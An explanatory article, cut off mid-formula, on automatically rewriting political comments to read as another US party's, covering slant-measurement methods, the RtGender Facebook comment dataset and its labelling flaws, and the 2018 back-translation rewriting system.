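# Automatic political-slant transfer: rewriting text in a partisan style, and what it means for political persuasion

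## What is political slant, and what does it mean to transfer it?

Political-slant transfer is the automatic rewriting of a text so that it reads as if a supporter of another party wrote it, while its message is supposed to stay the same. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced the task in 2018, using comments left on the Facebook pages of members of the US Congress. It belongs to a larger field called text style transfer, in which programs learn, for example, to make a sentence more formal or more like Shakespeare. Politics is an awkward fit for that field because it is far from obvious that a party's way of talking can be separated from what the party wants. This question matters to linguists and to anyone who fears that such rewriting could help persuade large numbers of voters.

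The standard example of political-slant transfer comes from *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation* (Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2018). The original comment, labelled Democratic, is "i thank you, rep. visclosky", addressed to a congressman from Indiana. The Republican version is "i'm praying for you sir". The paper also gives a version meant to sound more Democratic than the original, "i thank you, senator visclosky", which wrongly calls the representative a senator.

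Even a comment this short has content, stance, style and political slant. Its content is what it conveys, here that somebody is grateful to a congressman. Its stance is the position it takes for or against something, here in favour of Visclosky. Its style is how it is written (brief, polite, no capital letters). Its political slant is whatever in the text suggests which party or side the author belongs to. The phrase about praying for a congressman is a party cue, even though no Republican policy requires such prayer.

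Content, stance, style and slant can vary separately, as some invented sentences show. "Repeal the estate tax" and "repeal the death tax" have the same content and stance, but the second sounds Republican. "Keep the death tax" reverses the stance but still uses the Republican wording. "One would respectfully urge repeal of the estate tax" changes the style but barely changes the slant.

In real comments, slant is rarely easy to separate from content and stance. Prabhumoye and colleagues write that topic and sentiment reveal a commenter's slant, and their examples support this. One Democratic sentence asks for "more strong voices like yours fighting for gun control". A Republican version would have to drop gun control, which removes the content, or oppose it, which reverses the stance. The researchers therefore didn't require a rewrite to keep the full meaning. It had to keep the commenter's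 *intent*, such as thanking a representative, and change the visible affiliation. But when they asked people to judge the results, the question was about "changing the political position", which sounds much more like stance than slant.

Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in their survey *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, doubt that political style can be cleanly separated from content. They argue that a political role constrains what people say as well as how they say it. A police chief, for example, is expected to praise order over anarchy, whatever the wording. They place political slant among the styles that overlap with content, and changing these styles tends to lose much of the meaning.

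There is evidence that political slant can be at least partly separated from topic in single words and short phrases. *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* (Webson, Chen and colleagues, 2020) draws on an old distinction from the philosophy of language. The two phrases in its title have the same denotation, because they refer to the same people, but different connotations, which the study equates with the speaker's party. Language software usually represents a word as a list of numbers computed from the contexts in which it appears, and these numbers mix denotation with connotation. Webson and colleagues trained one network to keep what identifies the topic and discard what identifies the party, and a second network to do the reverse. They then took strongly partisan words from congressional speeches and examined each word's ten nearest neighbours, the words with the most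 similar numbers. In the original representation, 76% of the neighbours leaned toward the same party as the word itself. In the denotation version, that fell to 59%, while the share of neighbours on the same topic rose from 35% to 53%. The method therefore removed much of the party signal while preserving the topic, but some of the signal remained, and isolated words are a much easier case than whole sentences.

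### Measuring slant by counting phrases

Economists measured slant years before anyone tried to transfer it. To study why American newspapers lean the way they do, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, scored each newspaper by estimating how Republican its district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

The data came from the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of what members say on the floor. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Both phrases name the same federal tax on the assets of people who have died. A senior Republican staffer described training members to say "death tax", on the theory that an estate tax sounds like a problem for the wealthy and a death tax sounds like a problem for everyone. Newspapers differed in the same way. The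 Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times used it only 1.3 times as often.

To go from one telling pair to a general measure, Gentzkow and Shapiro counted every two- and three-word phrase by party. They threw out phrases that newspapers almost never print (such as "yield the remainder of my time") and phrases so common that they tell you nothing. They ranked the rest by a standard statistic for lopsidedness:

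χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

Here R and D count how many times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and R′ and D′ count their uses of all other phrases of the same length. A plain ratio of R to D would have favoured phrases that one Republican happened to say once and no Democrat said. They kept the top 500 phrases of each length.

Next comes the link to ideology. For each member of Congress they knew George W. Bush's share of the 2004 two-party vote in the member's district or state. For each phrase they fitted a straight line, with intercept *a* and slope *b*, relating that vote share to how large a part of the member's tracked phrases this one made up. A newspaper's slant is then the vote share that best fits its own phrase shares *f*, summed over all the phrases:

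slant = Σ b(f − a) / Σ b²

A small example helps. All the numbers in it are invented, and it tracks three phrases where the real measure tracks a thousand.

| Uses per 100 tracked phrases (invented) | Member from a 30% Bush district | Member from a 70% Bush district | Newspaper as printed | Newspaper after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "death tax" | 20 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| "estate tax" | 60 | 20 | 50 | 20 |
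| "highway bill" | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Slant score | 30% | 70% | 40% | 70% |

The slopes are +1 for "death tax", −1 for "estate tax" and 0 for "highway bill", which doesn't affect the score because both sides use it equally. The intercepts are −0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. For the newspaper as printed, the formula gives (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.4, so its language resembles that of a member of Congress whose district gave Bush 40% of the vote. Replacing 30 of the 50 mentions of "estate tax" with "death tax" is a pure case of slant transfer, because it raises the score to 0.7 without changing any reported fact.

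The real measure is much noisier. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it back to the members of Congress, the scores correlated at 0.61 with the members' actual ideology, so about 63% of the variation was noise. Scores for newspapers correlated at 0.40 with readers' own ratings of how conservative the papers were.

The bigger problem for rewriting is that the phrase list mixes wording with topics. Some entries are competing names for the same thing, like "tax relief" and "tax breaks", but many are just subjects that one party brought up more. The top Democratic phrases of 2005 include "Rosa Parks", "credit card" and "Arctic refuge", and the top Republican ones include "stem cell", "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry". These have no equivalent in the other party's vocabulary that a rewriter could substitute. One newspaper, the Chicago Defender, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the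 average, largely because it so often printed "African American", a phrase that predicts a liberal speaker in Congress. The economists dropped it from the sample. Because a measure like this reflects topic as well as wording, the easiest way to change a text's score is to change its subject.

Phrase lists also go out of date. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the list from the 2021 Congressional Record to score Reddit comments from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). In the new list, "gun violence" and "American rescue plan" mark Democrats, while "gas prices" and "voter ID laws" mark Republicans. The scores correlated positively but only modestly with those from each of seven machine-learning models that judge political leaning. Two reasonable measures can therefore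 give the same comment very different scores, so any claim that a program has changed a text's slant depends on the measure used.

### How a program learns to rewrite

Style transfer research usually measures style with a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. A political classifier trains on thousands of sentences labelled Democratic or Republican. It learns which words distinguish the two, so nobody has to list them, but it can learn differences in topic as easily as differences in wording.

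Ideally, a rewriting program would learn from parallel data, which are pairs of sentences that say the same thing in two styles. *Text Style Transfer* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the pair "he slew thy kinsman" and "he killed your relative" from a Shakespeare collection. With enough such pairs, the task resembles translation. Very few exist for politics, because hardly anyone writes the same comment once as a Democrat and once as a Republican. Researchers therefore mostly work with non-parallel data, which are separate sets of sentences from each side with no indication of which sentences match.

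The usual system has an encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a decoder, which writes a sentence from such a list. A decoder trained only on Republican-labelled sentences should rewrite a Democratic comment in a Republican style, provided that the numbers hold the comment's content and little about its party. Producing such numbers is difficult, and the 2018 system used a French translation to do it. Hu and colleagues call it an open question whether style and content can be separated in text at all. Text is harder to alter than pictures because changing one word may change what a sentence means, while nobody notices one changed pixel.

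A language model is a program trained to predict which words come next in a text. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) notes that large language models can rewrite text in many styles even without training data for the task. This makes rewriting much easier, since a user only has to ask, but it doesn't guarantee that the rewrite says the same thing as the original.

### The three usual tests

Researchers normally judge a rewrite on transfer accuracy, content preservation and fluency. Transfer accuracy is the share of rewritten sentences that the style classifier assigns to the target party. Content preservation is how much of the original meaning the rewrite keeps, according to an automatic score or human judges. Fluency is whether the rewrite reads like something a person would write. Researchers often estimate it with a language model, assuming that a sentence to which the model assigns a high probability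 is probably grammatical.

A rewrite has to meet all three criteria, because each is easy to meet alone. Hu and colleagues imagine a system that is asked to make "the pasta tastes bad!" positive and returns "the movie is great!", which is fluent and positive but no longer about the pasta. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) notes that a system could get a high accuracy score by outputting random sentences from the target style. A program that copies its input word for word preserves the content perfectly but transfers no style. When Hu and colleagues reran 19 systems on restaurant reviews, none came first on every measure. One reached 83.1% accuracy, but its word overlap with the originals was only about 8%, excluding very common words and sentiment words.

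The most common automatic score for content is BLEU, which comes from machine translation and measures how many words and short runs of words a text shares with a reference text. Style transfer rarely has a reference text, so researchers often compare the rewrite with the original.

Visclosky's thank-you note shows the problem with scoring by word overlap. "i thank you, senator visclosky" would score well because it repeats nearly every word of the original, even though it gets his job wrong. "i'm praying for you sir", which is meant to show the task done properly, would score close to zero. Prabhumoye and colleagues tried BLEU and similar measures, found that they captured meaning badly, and used human judges instead. They also point out that the right standard depends on the purpose: changing "salad" to "chicken" does little harm in a complaint about a restaurant's service, but in an order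 it changes what the customer is served.

Newer scores compare meanings instead of words, but they have part of the same problem. *Mind the Style Gap* explains that a similarity score has no information about which changes the style required. It therefore cannot distinguish a change of style from a mistake in content, and the score falls further as the style changes more. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) also warns that the usual similarity measures can miss the nuances of a style change. This is a serious defect for politics, because the most worrying rewrites are those that change the style most.

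### Three depths of rewriting

Rewrites differ in how much they change. The shallowest replace only words, such as "estate tax" with "death tax". Reframing goes deeper, presenting the same facts or proposal from another angle. The deepest rewrites replace the arguments, supporting the same conclusion with different reasons.

An invented example is "Keep the estate tax, because it falls on a few large fortunes and the money goes to schools." Swapping words changes "estate tax" to "death tax" and keeps both facts. Reframing the sentence might give "Keep the estate tax, because it funds schools and most families pay nothing toward it." The facts are nearly the same, but the reader now considers them as a taxpayer. Replacing the argument might give "Keep the estate tax, because people should earn their living, not inherit it." This version still supports the tax, but it drops the point about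 schools and adds a moral claim the author never made.

Only word swaps and reframing can plausibly be said to keep a text's content. Hu and colleagues define content as the subject matter or the argument that the author wants to deliver, so a new argument is new content even if it supports the same conclusion. The case is stronger for word swaps than for reframing, but there is no sharp line between them. In 2005 the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to say "personal accounts", never "private accounts", when describing President Bush's plan for Social Security, the public pension system. Gentzkow and Shapiro quote his explanation that two-thirds of Americans wanted to "personalize" the system, while only one-third would "privatize" it. He wrote that the first word suggests ownership and the second suggests a profit motive, with winners and losers. Luntz changed only one word,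 but by his own account the change also presented the plan differently.

Automatic scores don't help much to distinguish these depths. A good reframing and a replaced argument can both share few words with the original, and a party classifier can assign both to the target party. Someone has to read the output to tell which of the two a program has produced.

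## Where do the training comments come from, and what do their party labels measure?

The comments used for political-slant transfer come from *RtGender* (Voigt, Jurgens and colleagues, 2018), a dataset of more than 25 million online comments built to study how people respond to men and to women. Its comments come from Facebook, Reddit, the lecture site TED and the fitness network Fitocracy. The largest part consists of comments to members of Congress. Every member's party is public knowledge, so researchers could later use these comments to study politics.

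### Collecting the comments

Voigt and colleagues took names from Wikipedia's category pages, which list people by occupation and sometimes by gender. A program searched Facebook for each name and accepted a page only if the exact name appeared in the top three results, Facebook had verified the page, and the page belonged to a suitable category and listed a gender. The program then downloaded the page's posts and the comments under them.

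The slant-transfer dataset includes only top-level comments, which reply directly to a post rather than to another comment, so that every comment would address the politician. This mostly works, but people also use top-level comments to argue with each other. For example, a public copy of the data on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site, contains the sentence "do you mean bernie sanders from vt, kevi?" Commenters may also be reacting to a photo or link rather than the post's text.

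The politicians' part has 399,037 posts and 13,866,507 comments, with about 35 comments per post and 27 words per comment. The text of the RtGender paper gives the number of politicians as 412 members of Congress, but its table lists 306 men and 96 women, a total of 402. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and later papers repeat the 412 figure. The difference is too small to affect any of the results below.

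### The label belongs to the page

Voigt and colleagues recorded each politician's party so that researchers could control for it when comparing responses to men and women. Prabhumoye and colleagues instead used party as the attribute for their model to learn. In their data, each comment is labeled with the party of the politician whose page it appeared on, and how the commenters themselves voted is unknown.

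If a Republican mocks gun control on a Democratic senator's page, the dataset labels the comment Democratic. The style classifier is then trained on it as an example of how Democrats write, and a rewriting program is trained to produce sentences like it. Something like this seems to have happened. The first 100 sentences in the Hugging Face copy are all labelled Democratic, and they include "ahhh the uninformed people calling for more gun control", "i don't get why everyone thinks trump is racist, i haven't seen it", and a comment urging a politician to "do something all democrats hate, compromise!" Democrats may have written all three, but they are odd examples of Democratic style.

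Deleting the hostile comments wouldn't solve the problem, because many of them come from the politician's own side. *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias* (Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses the same Facebook comments and quotes a commenter who calls a member of Congress a "DINO" ("Democrat in Name Only") and hopes that "another real Democrat" will run against them. The comment is hostile, but its Democratic label is probably correct.

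Wrong labels can make the difference between the parties look smaller than it is. Suppose 80% of the comments on each party's pages come from supporters and 20% from opponents, and a certain phrase appears in 10% of comments by Republicans and 2% of comments by Democrats. The phrase then appears in 8.4% of comments on Republican pages (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) and 3.6% on Democratic pages, so a fivefold difference shrinks to a little over twofold. Wrong labels also distort accuracy scores. A judge who knew every commenter's true party would agree with the page labels only 80% of the time, and a classifier could score higher by recognising which party's page a comment came from instead of the commenter's own party.

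The true share of opponents in the corpus is unknown, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Illuminating an Ecosystem of Partisan Websites* (2018) found that the people who interacted with partisan Facebook pages overlapped far more between pages on the same side than between pages on opposite sides, which suggests that page labels are right more often than not. On Reddit, however, *Political Discussions in Homogeneous and Cross-Cutting Communication Spaces* (2019) found that Trump supporters often replied to Clinton supporters inside Clinton's own forum. *From Attention to Dialogue* (2026) found that 32% of Republican legislators' replies on Twitter crossed party lines, compared with 5.6% of Democratic legislators' replies. If ordinary commenters behaved the same way, the Democratic label would be much less reliable than the Republican one.

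The corpus overrepresents people responding to partisan conflict, because posts that express it tend to attract more comments. Pew Research Center found that congressional posts expressing disagreement with the other party drew almost three times as many comments as posts that didn't. In a later study, *Taking Sides on Facebook* (2018), Pew found that a growing share of the emoji reactions to congressional posts showed anger. The angry users weren't necessarily opponents, since supporters may share the politician's outrage.

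### From comments to training sentences

Prabhumoye and colleagues trained on single sentences rather than whole comments. They first prepared a set of restaurant and business reviews for changing a writer's apparent gender. They split each review into sentences and gave every sentence its review's gender label. Then they removed neutral sentences, such as "thank you", and any sentence whose likelihood of coming from the labelled gender was below 0.7, the only threshold they tried.

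The paper says only that the political comments were processed and filtered "similarly". Presumably, each sentence was labeled with the party of the page it came from and kept only if it sounded typical enough of that party. The paper doesn't say whether the threshold was again 0.7, or which model estimated the likelihoods.

They divided what was left into four parts, with equal numbers of Republican and Democratic sentences overall:

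| Part | Sentences | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier training | 80,000 | teaching the style classifier |
| Generator training | 540,000 | teaching the rewriting system |
| Development | 4,000 | checking the system during its construction |
| Test | 56,000 | final measurements |

That makes 680,000 sentences, or about one for every 20 comments in the original corpus. The filter may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers also balanced the parties and capped sentences at 50 words and punctuation marks combined. Sentences average 16.18 words for Republicans and 16.01 for Democrats.

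A filter like this should remove some of the wrongly labelled sentences. If a sentence on a Democratic page sounds strongly Republican, its estimated likelihood of being Democratic should be low, and the filter should remove it. But the Democratic sentences in the public copy still include "i'm not equal to men" and "she wants to be moved to treasure island in san francisco bay". The full comments may have made the party clear, but these sentences alone don't.

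The style classifier trained on this data assigns 92% of sentences to the correct page party, where guessing would get 50%. That is impressive for 16 words of text, but the filter made the task easier by removing sentences that were hard to classify. The 92% doesn't measure how well the classifier would do on unfiltered comments, or how often it identifies the commenter's own party, which nobody recorded.

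### Names give the party away

Names probably account for some of the 92%. Roughly a third of the first 100 sentences in the Hugging Face copy name, or seem to name, a member of Congress on the Democratic side. One commenter enjoyed meeting "senator warren" at Salem State University, another thanks "congresswoman waters", and a third writes "nice job ms. shaheen!" A classifier can label these correctly without recognizing Democratic style, by learning that comments containing "senator warren" are usually posted on a Democrat's page.

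First names can also indicate party. "happy birthday jerry" and "got your back, jon" have no political content, yet they passed a filter meant to remove neutral sentences, probably because the filter had also learned to associate those names with a party. The examples Prabhumoye and colleagues chose for their paper contain similar clues. A Republican one begins "thank u james", and a Democratic one gives thanks on behalf of public school teachers in "nh" (New Hampshire).

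A rewriting program can therefore raise its transfer accuracy just by swapping one politician's name for another's, which changes the person addressed but not the style.

Field and Tsvetkov took precautions against this when they trained a classifier on the same corpus to guess whether a comment addressed a man or a woman. They replaced the addressee's first and last names with a placeholder and made sure that no politician appeared in both the training and the test data. They also trained the model to ignore words associated with particular people. Even so, the names of states remained among its most influential words. The slant-transfer paper describes a weaker safeguard, which was to remove training sentences that also occur in the development or test data. With that safeguard, "thank you senator warren" can still appear in the training data and "senator warren, please run" in the test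 data.

### Finding the words that mark a party

Prabhumoye and colleagues gave the classifier two lists of words, one typical of each party. For each word in a sentence, the classifier receives two extra signals showing whether the word is on the Democratic list and whether it is on the Republican list. The lists come from a method in *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), a study of US Senate speeches.

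Simpler methods rank the wrong words highest. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's favors very common words, because small chance differences in "the" or "to" add up to many uses. Dividing one rate by the other favors very rare words. In Senate speeches on abortion, the odds of a Republican using some form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which makes sense. But the ratio for "April", which has no obvious connection to abortion, was even higher, at 7.4.

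Monroe and colleagues deal with both problems at once. They start from the assumption that the parties use each word equally often, and demand more evidence before believing otherwise when a word is rare. In practice, they add some imaginary text to each party's speech, in which every word appears at its normal rate. Statisticians call this an informative prior. They then compare the odds of the word in the two parties:

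δ = ln[(r + a) / (N₁ + A − r − a)] − ln[(d + a) / (N₂ + A − d − a)]

Here r and d are the Republican and Democratic uses of the word, and N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of words from each party. A is the length of the imaginary text, and a is the number of times the word appears in it. A positive δ means the word leans Republican. The last step divides δ by its approximate standard error, which is large for rare words:

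z = δ / √(1/(r + a) + 1/(d + a))

In the following invented example, each party has written 100,000 words and the text has 10,000. Each word's normal rate is its rate in both parties' comments combined.

| Word | Republican uses | Democratic uses | a | δ | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 5,100 | 5,000 | 505 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| "praying" | 80 | 20 | 5 | 1.22 | 0.23 | 5.4 |
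| "april" | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.04 | 2.64 | 1.2 |

Subtraction would rank "the" first, with 100 extra Republican uses, while division would rank "april" first, since no Democrat used it. The z-score ranks "praying" first because it is the only one of the three words whose difference is both large and unlikely to be chance. On the real abortion speeches, adding the prior removed words such as "the", "you" and "of" from the top of the Republican list and brought in "infant" and "brutal".

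The method finds words that one group uses more, whatever the reason. In these comments, those words could easily include politicians' names, and they could also include words that reflect a topic rather than a way of discussing it. To avoid mixing the two, Monroe and colleagues sorted speeches by topic before comparing the parties, a step they call crucial. Within the topic of abortion, they found Republicans talking about babies and Democrats about women, a real difference in framing. The slant-transfer paper mentions no such sorting, so its lists may mix differences in wording with differences in topic, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase list did.

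### Do both parties' pages cover the same topics?

Voigt and colleagues argue that the congressional data already controls strongly for content, because members of Congress tend to discuss similar topics. If that were true, sorting by topic would matter less.

Their own results support the argument only in part. A simple model guessed a politician's gender from the text of a post with 63.9% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for actors, athletes and other public figures. Politicians' posts therefore differ less by gender, but they still differ. Field and Tsvetkov found that posts by women in Congress more often contained "sexual" and "assault", while posts by men more often contained "Obamacare", "Iran" and "spending". A comment about assault may therefore reflect the subject of the post rather than how people talk to women.

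Those comparisons concern gender, but there is little reason to expect the two parties to be more alike. Courthouse News reported on a Pew study of nearly half a million posts by members of Congress from January 2015 to July 2017. About 48% of the news links in those posts went to national outlets that members of one party preferred. Republicans linked to the right-wing site Breitbart nearly 700 times, and Democrats never did. People commenting under a Breitbart story and people commenting under a story from a liberal outlet often discuss different events, so their comments differ in more than style.

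Matching posts can reduce this problem. Field and Tsvetkov paired each post by a woman with a post by a man that a model judged equally likely to come from a woman, and discarded posts without a match. The same could be done with Republican and Democratic posts, but matching can discard most of the data. It cut Field and Tsvetkov's training set from 6.9 million comments to 256,000. The slant-transfer paper describes no matching, so its labels mix a party's wording with the subjects on its politicians' pages.

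### The people who wrote the comments

Voigt and colleagues removed the commenters' identities and replaced Facebook's user and post numbers with random ones. Each person has a single random number, so researchers can link a person's comments without knowing who wrote them. The data also keeps first names so that researchers can estimate commenters' genders. This is reasonable protection against casual identification, but people disclose a lot in the comments themselves. In the public copy, one woman mentions her husband's death from the effects of Agent Orange.

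According to the paper, all the comments were public. It doesn't mention asking the commenters for consent, which would have been nearly impossible with millions of people. Someone who congratulated a senator in 2016 had little reason to expect that the comment would be used to train a program that imitates Democrats.

The conditions of use have also loosened as the data has spread. Voigt and colleagues require researchers to type their name and agree to use RtGender only for "non-commercial, non-nefarious research purposes" before downloading it from its official page. Prabhumoye and colleagues link directly to the political sentences on their own page and ask only for citations. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for rtGender* lists the licence as "unknown" and leaves the section on personal information blank. The site also hosts a copy of the political sentences, but describes them as tweets.

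The comments are also old. Many sentences in that copy are about the 2016 election, including a long quarrel between supporters of Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton. One commenter says their conscience would not allow a vote for Clinton. The dataset groups both camps into a single Democratic style and has no label for independents, smaller parties or any country other than the United States.

### Does a party classifier work on other kinds of text?

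A classifier trained on Facebook comments would be more useful if it had learned something general about how Republicans and Democrats write. In *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, Yan, Das and colleagues tested whether party classifiers generalise in this way. They used speeches from the Congressional Record, articles from the liberal site Salon and the conservative site Townhall, and pages from the liberal wiki RationalWiki and the conservative wiki Conservapedia. They always trained and tested on texts from the same year so that changes in language over time would not affect the results.

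They scored the classifiers by AUC. Take one Republican and one Democratic text at random: the AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks the Republican one as more Republican. A perfect classifier scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. These are the results for a standard classifier that counts two-word phrases:

| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the wikis |
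|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| The wikis | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The classifier does very well when it is trained and tested on the same kind of text, but it is often no better than chance when tested on another kind. A neural network did about as badly, and a technique for adapting classifiers to new kinds of text raised the best result only from 0.67 to 0.69.

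Yan and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers had missed a common party language. They trained a classifier on some of the Salon and Townhall articles, then added the speeches from Congress to the training data. The speeches never helped, and they made the classifier worse once it had at least 10% of the articles. Townhall columnists and Republicans in Congress seem to sound different from each other.

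Some results were better. When the classifier trained on Congress worked one topic at a time, it reached 0.82 on media articles about the five easiest topics, which included health care and climate change. When Yan and colleagues pooled all the text from each member of the House, a classifier trained on speeches recognised parties from press releases with an AUC of 0.99. But that test gave it up to 100 press releases per politician, and the same politicians' offices produced both kinds of text, whereas a slant-transfer classifier has to judge a single sentence by someone whose writing it has not seen.

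Within each party, Yan and colleagues found very little relation between how Republican the classifier rated a member's language and how conservatively the member voted. The classifier's confidence therefore doesn't measure how extreme a text is, and a rewrite that scores 99% Republican isn't necessarily more conservative than one that scores 70%.

Classifiers also do worse on text written years after their training data. One trained on Salon and Townhall articles from 2006 scored 0.87 on articles from 2007, but its scores fell considerably on later years. These tests didn't include Facebook comments, so they don't show exactly how far the 92% would fall on a campaign email or a newspaper article, but I expect a large drop.

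## How did the first system rewrite a comment for the other party?

In 2018, Prabhumoye and colleagues built a system that translated a comment into French and then began to translate it back into English. They replaced the last part of the translator, which writes the English, with a program that had learned to write only from comments on one party's pages. A Democratic comment was meant to come out as something a Republican might have written.

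### One comment, step by step

The comment to Representative Visclosky goes through three stages.

An English-to-French translator turns "i thank you, rep. visclosky" into "je vous remercie, rep. visclosky". Prabhumoye and colleagues trained this translator and a French-to-English one on about 5.4 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, news commentary and the web. Neither translator uses party labels.

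The French sentence then goes into the encoder of the French-to-English translator. The researchers discarded the translator's decoder. The encoder turns the sentence into numbers, called *z*, which are supposed to hold the comment's meaning and little of its style. It stays fixed, so it is not trained on the Facebook comments, and it processes both parties' sentences the same way.

Finally, one of two new decoders writes an English sentence from *z*, one word at a time. The Democratic decoder produces "i thank you, senator visclosky" and the Republican one produces "i'm praying for you sir".

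The decoders differ because they were trained on different comments. The Republican decoder received French translations of comments from Republican pages, encoded as *z*, and learned to recover the original English. The Democratic decoder did the same with comments from Democratic pages. Each was trained on roughly 270,000 sentences, none of them paired with an equivalent from the other party. When the Republican decoder receives the *z* of a Democratic comment, it produces English in the style of Republican comments.

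If *z* still contains information about the party, the Republican decoder receives input unlike anything in its training, and its output is unpredictable.

The decoders also have access to more than a neutral summary of the meaning. They use attention, a mechanism that lets them draw on the numbers for each French word as they write. When the next word is outside a decoder's vocabulary of about 20,000 words, the decoder can copy one directly from the French. This helps preserve unusual words, but it also makes it easy for names and topics to carry over into the rewritten comment.

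### Why would translation hide an author's party?

The idea came from research on gender. Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues (2016), in *Personalized Machine Translation*, trained classifiers to tell whether a man or a woman had given a speech in the European Parliament. They tested the classifiers on original speeches, human translations and machine translations. Half the text came from men and half from women, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

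| Translation | Accuracy on originals | On machine translations | On human translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English into French | 77.3% | 60.1% | 56.5% |
| English into German | 77.1% | 63.9% | 59.7% |
| German into English | 76.1% | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| French into English | 81.4% | 77.6% | 75.0% |

Translating English into French removed most of the gender signal. Translation tends to produce common phrasings, so a writer's small personal habits disappear. But translating French into English removed very little of it, so the effect depends heavily on the languages.

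This is fairly weak evidence about political slant because Rabinovich and colleagues deliberately ignored topic words. Their classifiers used only function words (such as "also" and "perhaps") and grammatical patterns, and judged passages of about 1,000 words. A Facebook comment often reveals its party through a topic, such as gun control, or a name, such as Visclosky, and translation preserves both. The French step may well remove subtle habits of phrasing but leave the more obvious party cues.

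Prabhumoye and colleagues don't report how well a classifier could still identify the party from *z*, which would have tested the idea directly. The closest test is a comparison in their appendix with a plain auto-encoder, a system that encodes a sentence and then writes it out again. The style classifier assigned the intended party to the back-translation system's rewrites more often than to the auto-encoder's, by about 20 percentage points for Democratic rewrites and 31 for Republican ones. This suggests that the French step helped, but the appendix gives few details about how they built the auto-encoder, so some of the gap may have other causes.

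They chose French because it is close to English and has plenty of translated text to learn from. They guessed, but didn't test, that a more distant language such as Chinese would remove more style but damage the meaning more.

Later work outside politics supports the idea of such a trade-off. Liu and Koehn (2026), in *RT-SFT*, trained a language model to restyle sentences that had been translated into Chinese or German and back. They then tested it on new sentences, both with and without translating them there and back first. Translating first raised style accuracy by 1 to 11 percentage points across all four styles, but lowered word overlap with the reference rewrites each time. The gain was smallest for removing toxic language, where a small change of wording is often enough. Swapping "estate tax" for "death tax" is a similarly small change, so translating first might not help much with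 that either.

### What the decoders learn to optimise

Practice at recovering comments wouldn't necessarily make the output sound partisan enough. Prabhumoye and colleagues therefore added feedback from the style classifier. During training, the decoder adjusts its settings to make this total as small as possible:

L = L_recon + λ · L_class

The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how badly the decoder recovers the original comment:

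L_recon = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, z)

Here xₜ is the word at position *t* in the original, and *p* is the probability that the decoder gives it after the preceding words. Probabilities close to 1 give a loss close to 0. The second term, the classifier loss, measures how little the decoder's own sentence x̂ resembles the target party's comments:

L_class = −log q(s | x̂)

Here *s* is the target party, and *q* is the probability that the classifier assigns to it. The researchers set λ, the classifier's weight, to 15.

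The published equations leave out the minus signs. Taken literally, they would train the decoder to give the correct words the lowest possible probability. This must be a notation error, because the signs appear in the two earlier systems the paper builds on, described in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017) and *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2017).

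A weight of 15 can favour party cues even when they make the output much less accurate. Suppose the Republican decoder is being trained on "thank you sir", a comment from a Republican page that someone from either party could have written. The numbers below are invented.

| Decoder | Probabilities of the three original words | L_recon | Classifier's probability of "Republican" | 15 × L_class | Total |
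|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.6 | 7.66 | 8.68 |
| More partisan | 0.4, 0.45, 0.25 | 3.10 | 0.9 | 1.58 | 4.68 |

The more partisan decoder is half as likely to write each correct word, but its total loss is much lower, so training would push the decoder toward more partisan wording, perhaps "praying for you sir". The example shows only the direction of this effect, because its strength depends on details such as sentence length and whether the code averages the loss over words.

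A bigger gap is that the objective never directly penalises a rewrite for changing the meaning. The reconstruction loss compares a Republican comment with the Republican decoder's attempt to recover it, but no term compares a Democratic comment with its Republican rewrite. Preserving the meaning therefore depends on *z* working equally well for both parties.

### Getting the classifier's signal to the decoder

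Using a classifier this way is technically difficult because the decoder chooses whole words, while neural networks learn through small adjustments. If a small increase in one of the network's numbers reduces the loss, training increases that number. But if the decoder gives "praying" a score of 1.9 and "thankful" a score of 2, it writes "thankful". Raising the score of "praying" to 1.95 doesn't change the sentence, so the classifier's output stays the same and training gets no signal to raise the score further.

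Prabhumoye and colleagues borrowed a solution from Hu, Yang and colleagues. During training, the classifier receives a blend of all the possible words instead of one chosen word. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, so it can average the lists, giving more weight to words with higher scores. A slight rise in the score of "praying" then makes the blend slightly more like "praying", which slightly changes the classifier's output.

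The weights come from a function called the softmax. The weight of word *i*, with score oᵢ, is

wᵢ = exp(oᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ/τ)

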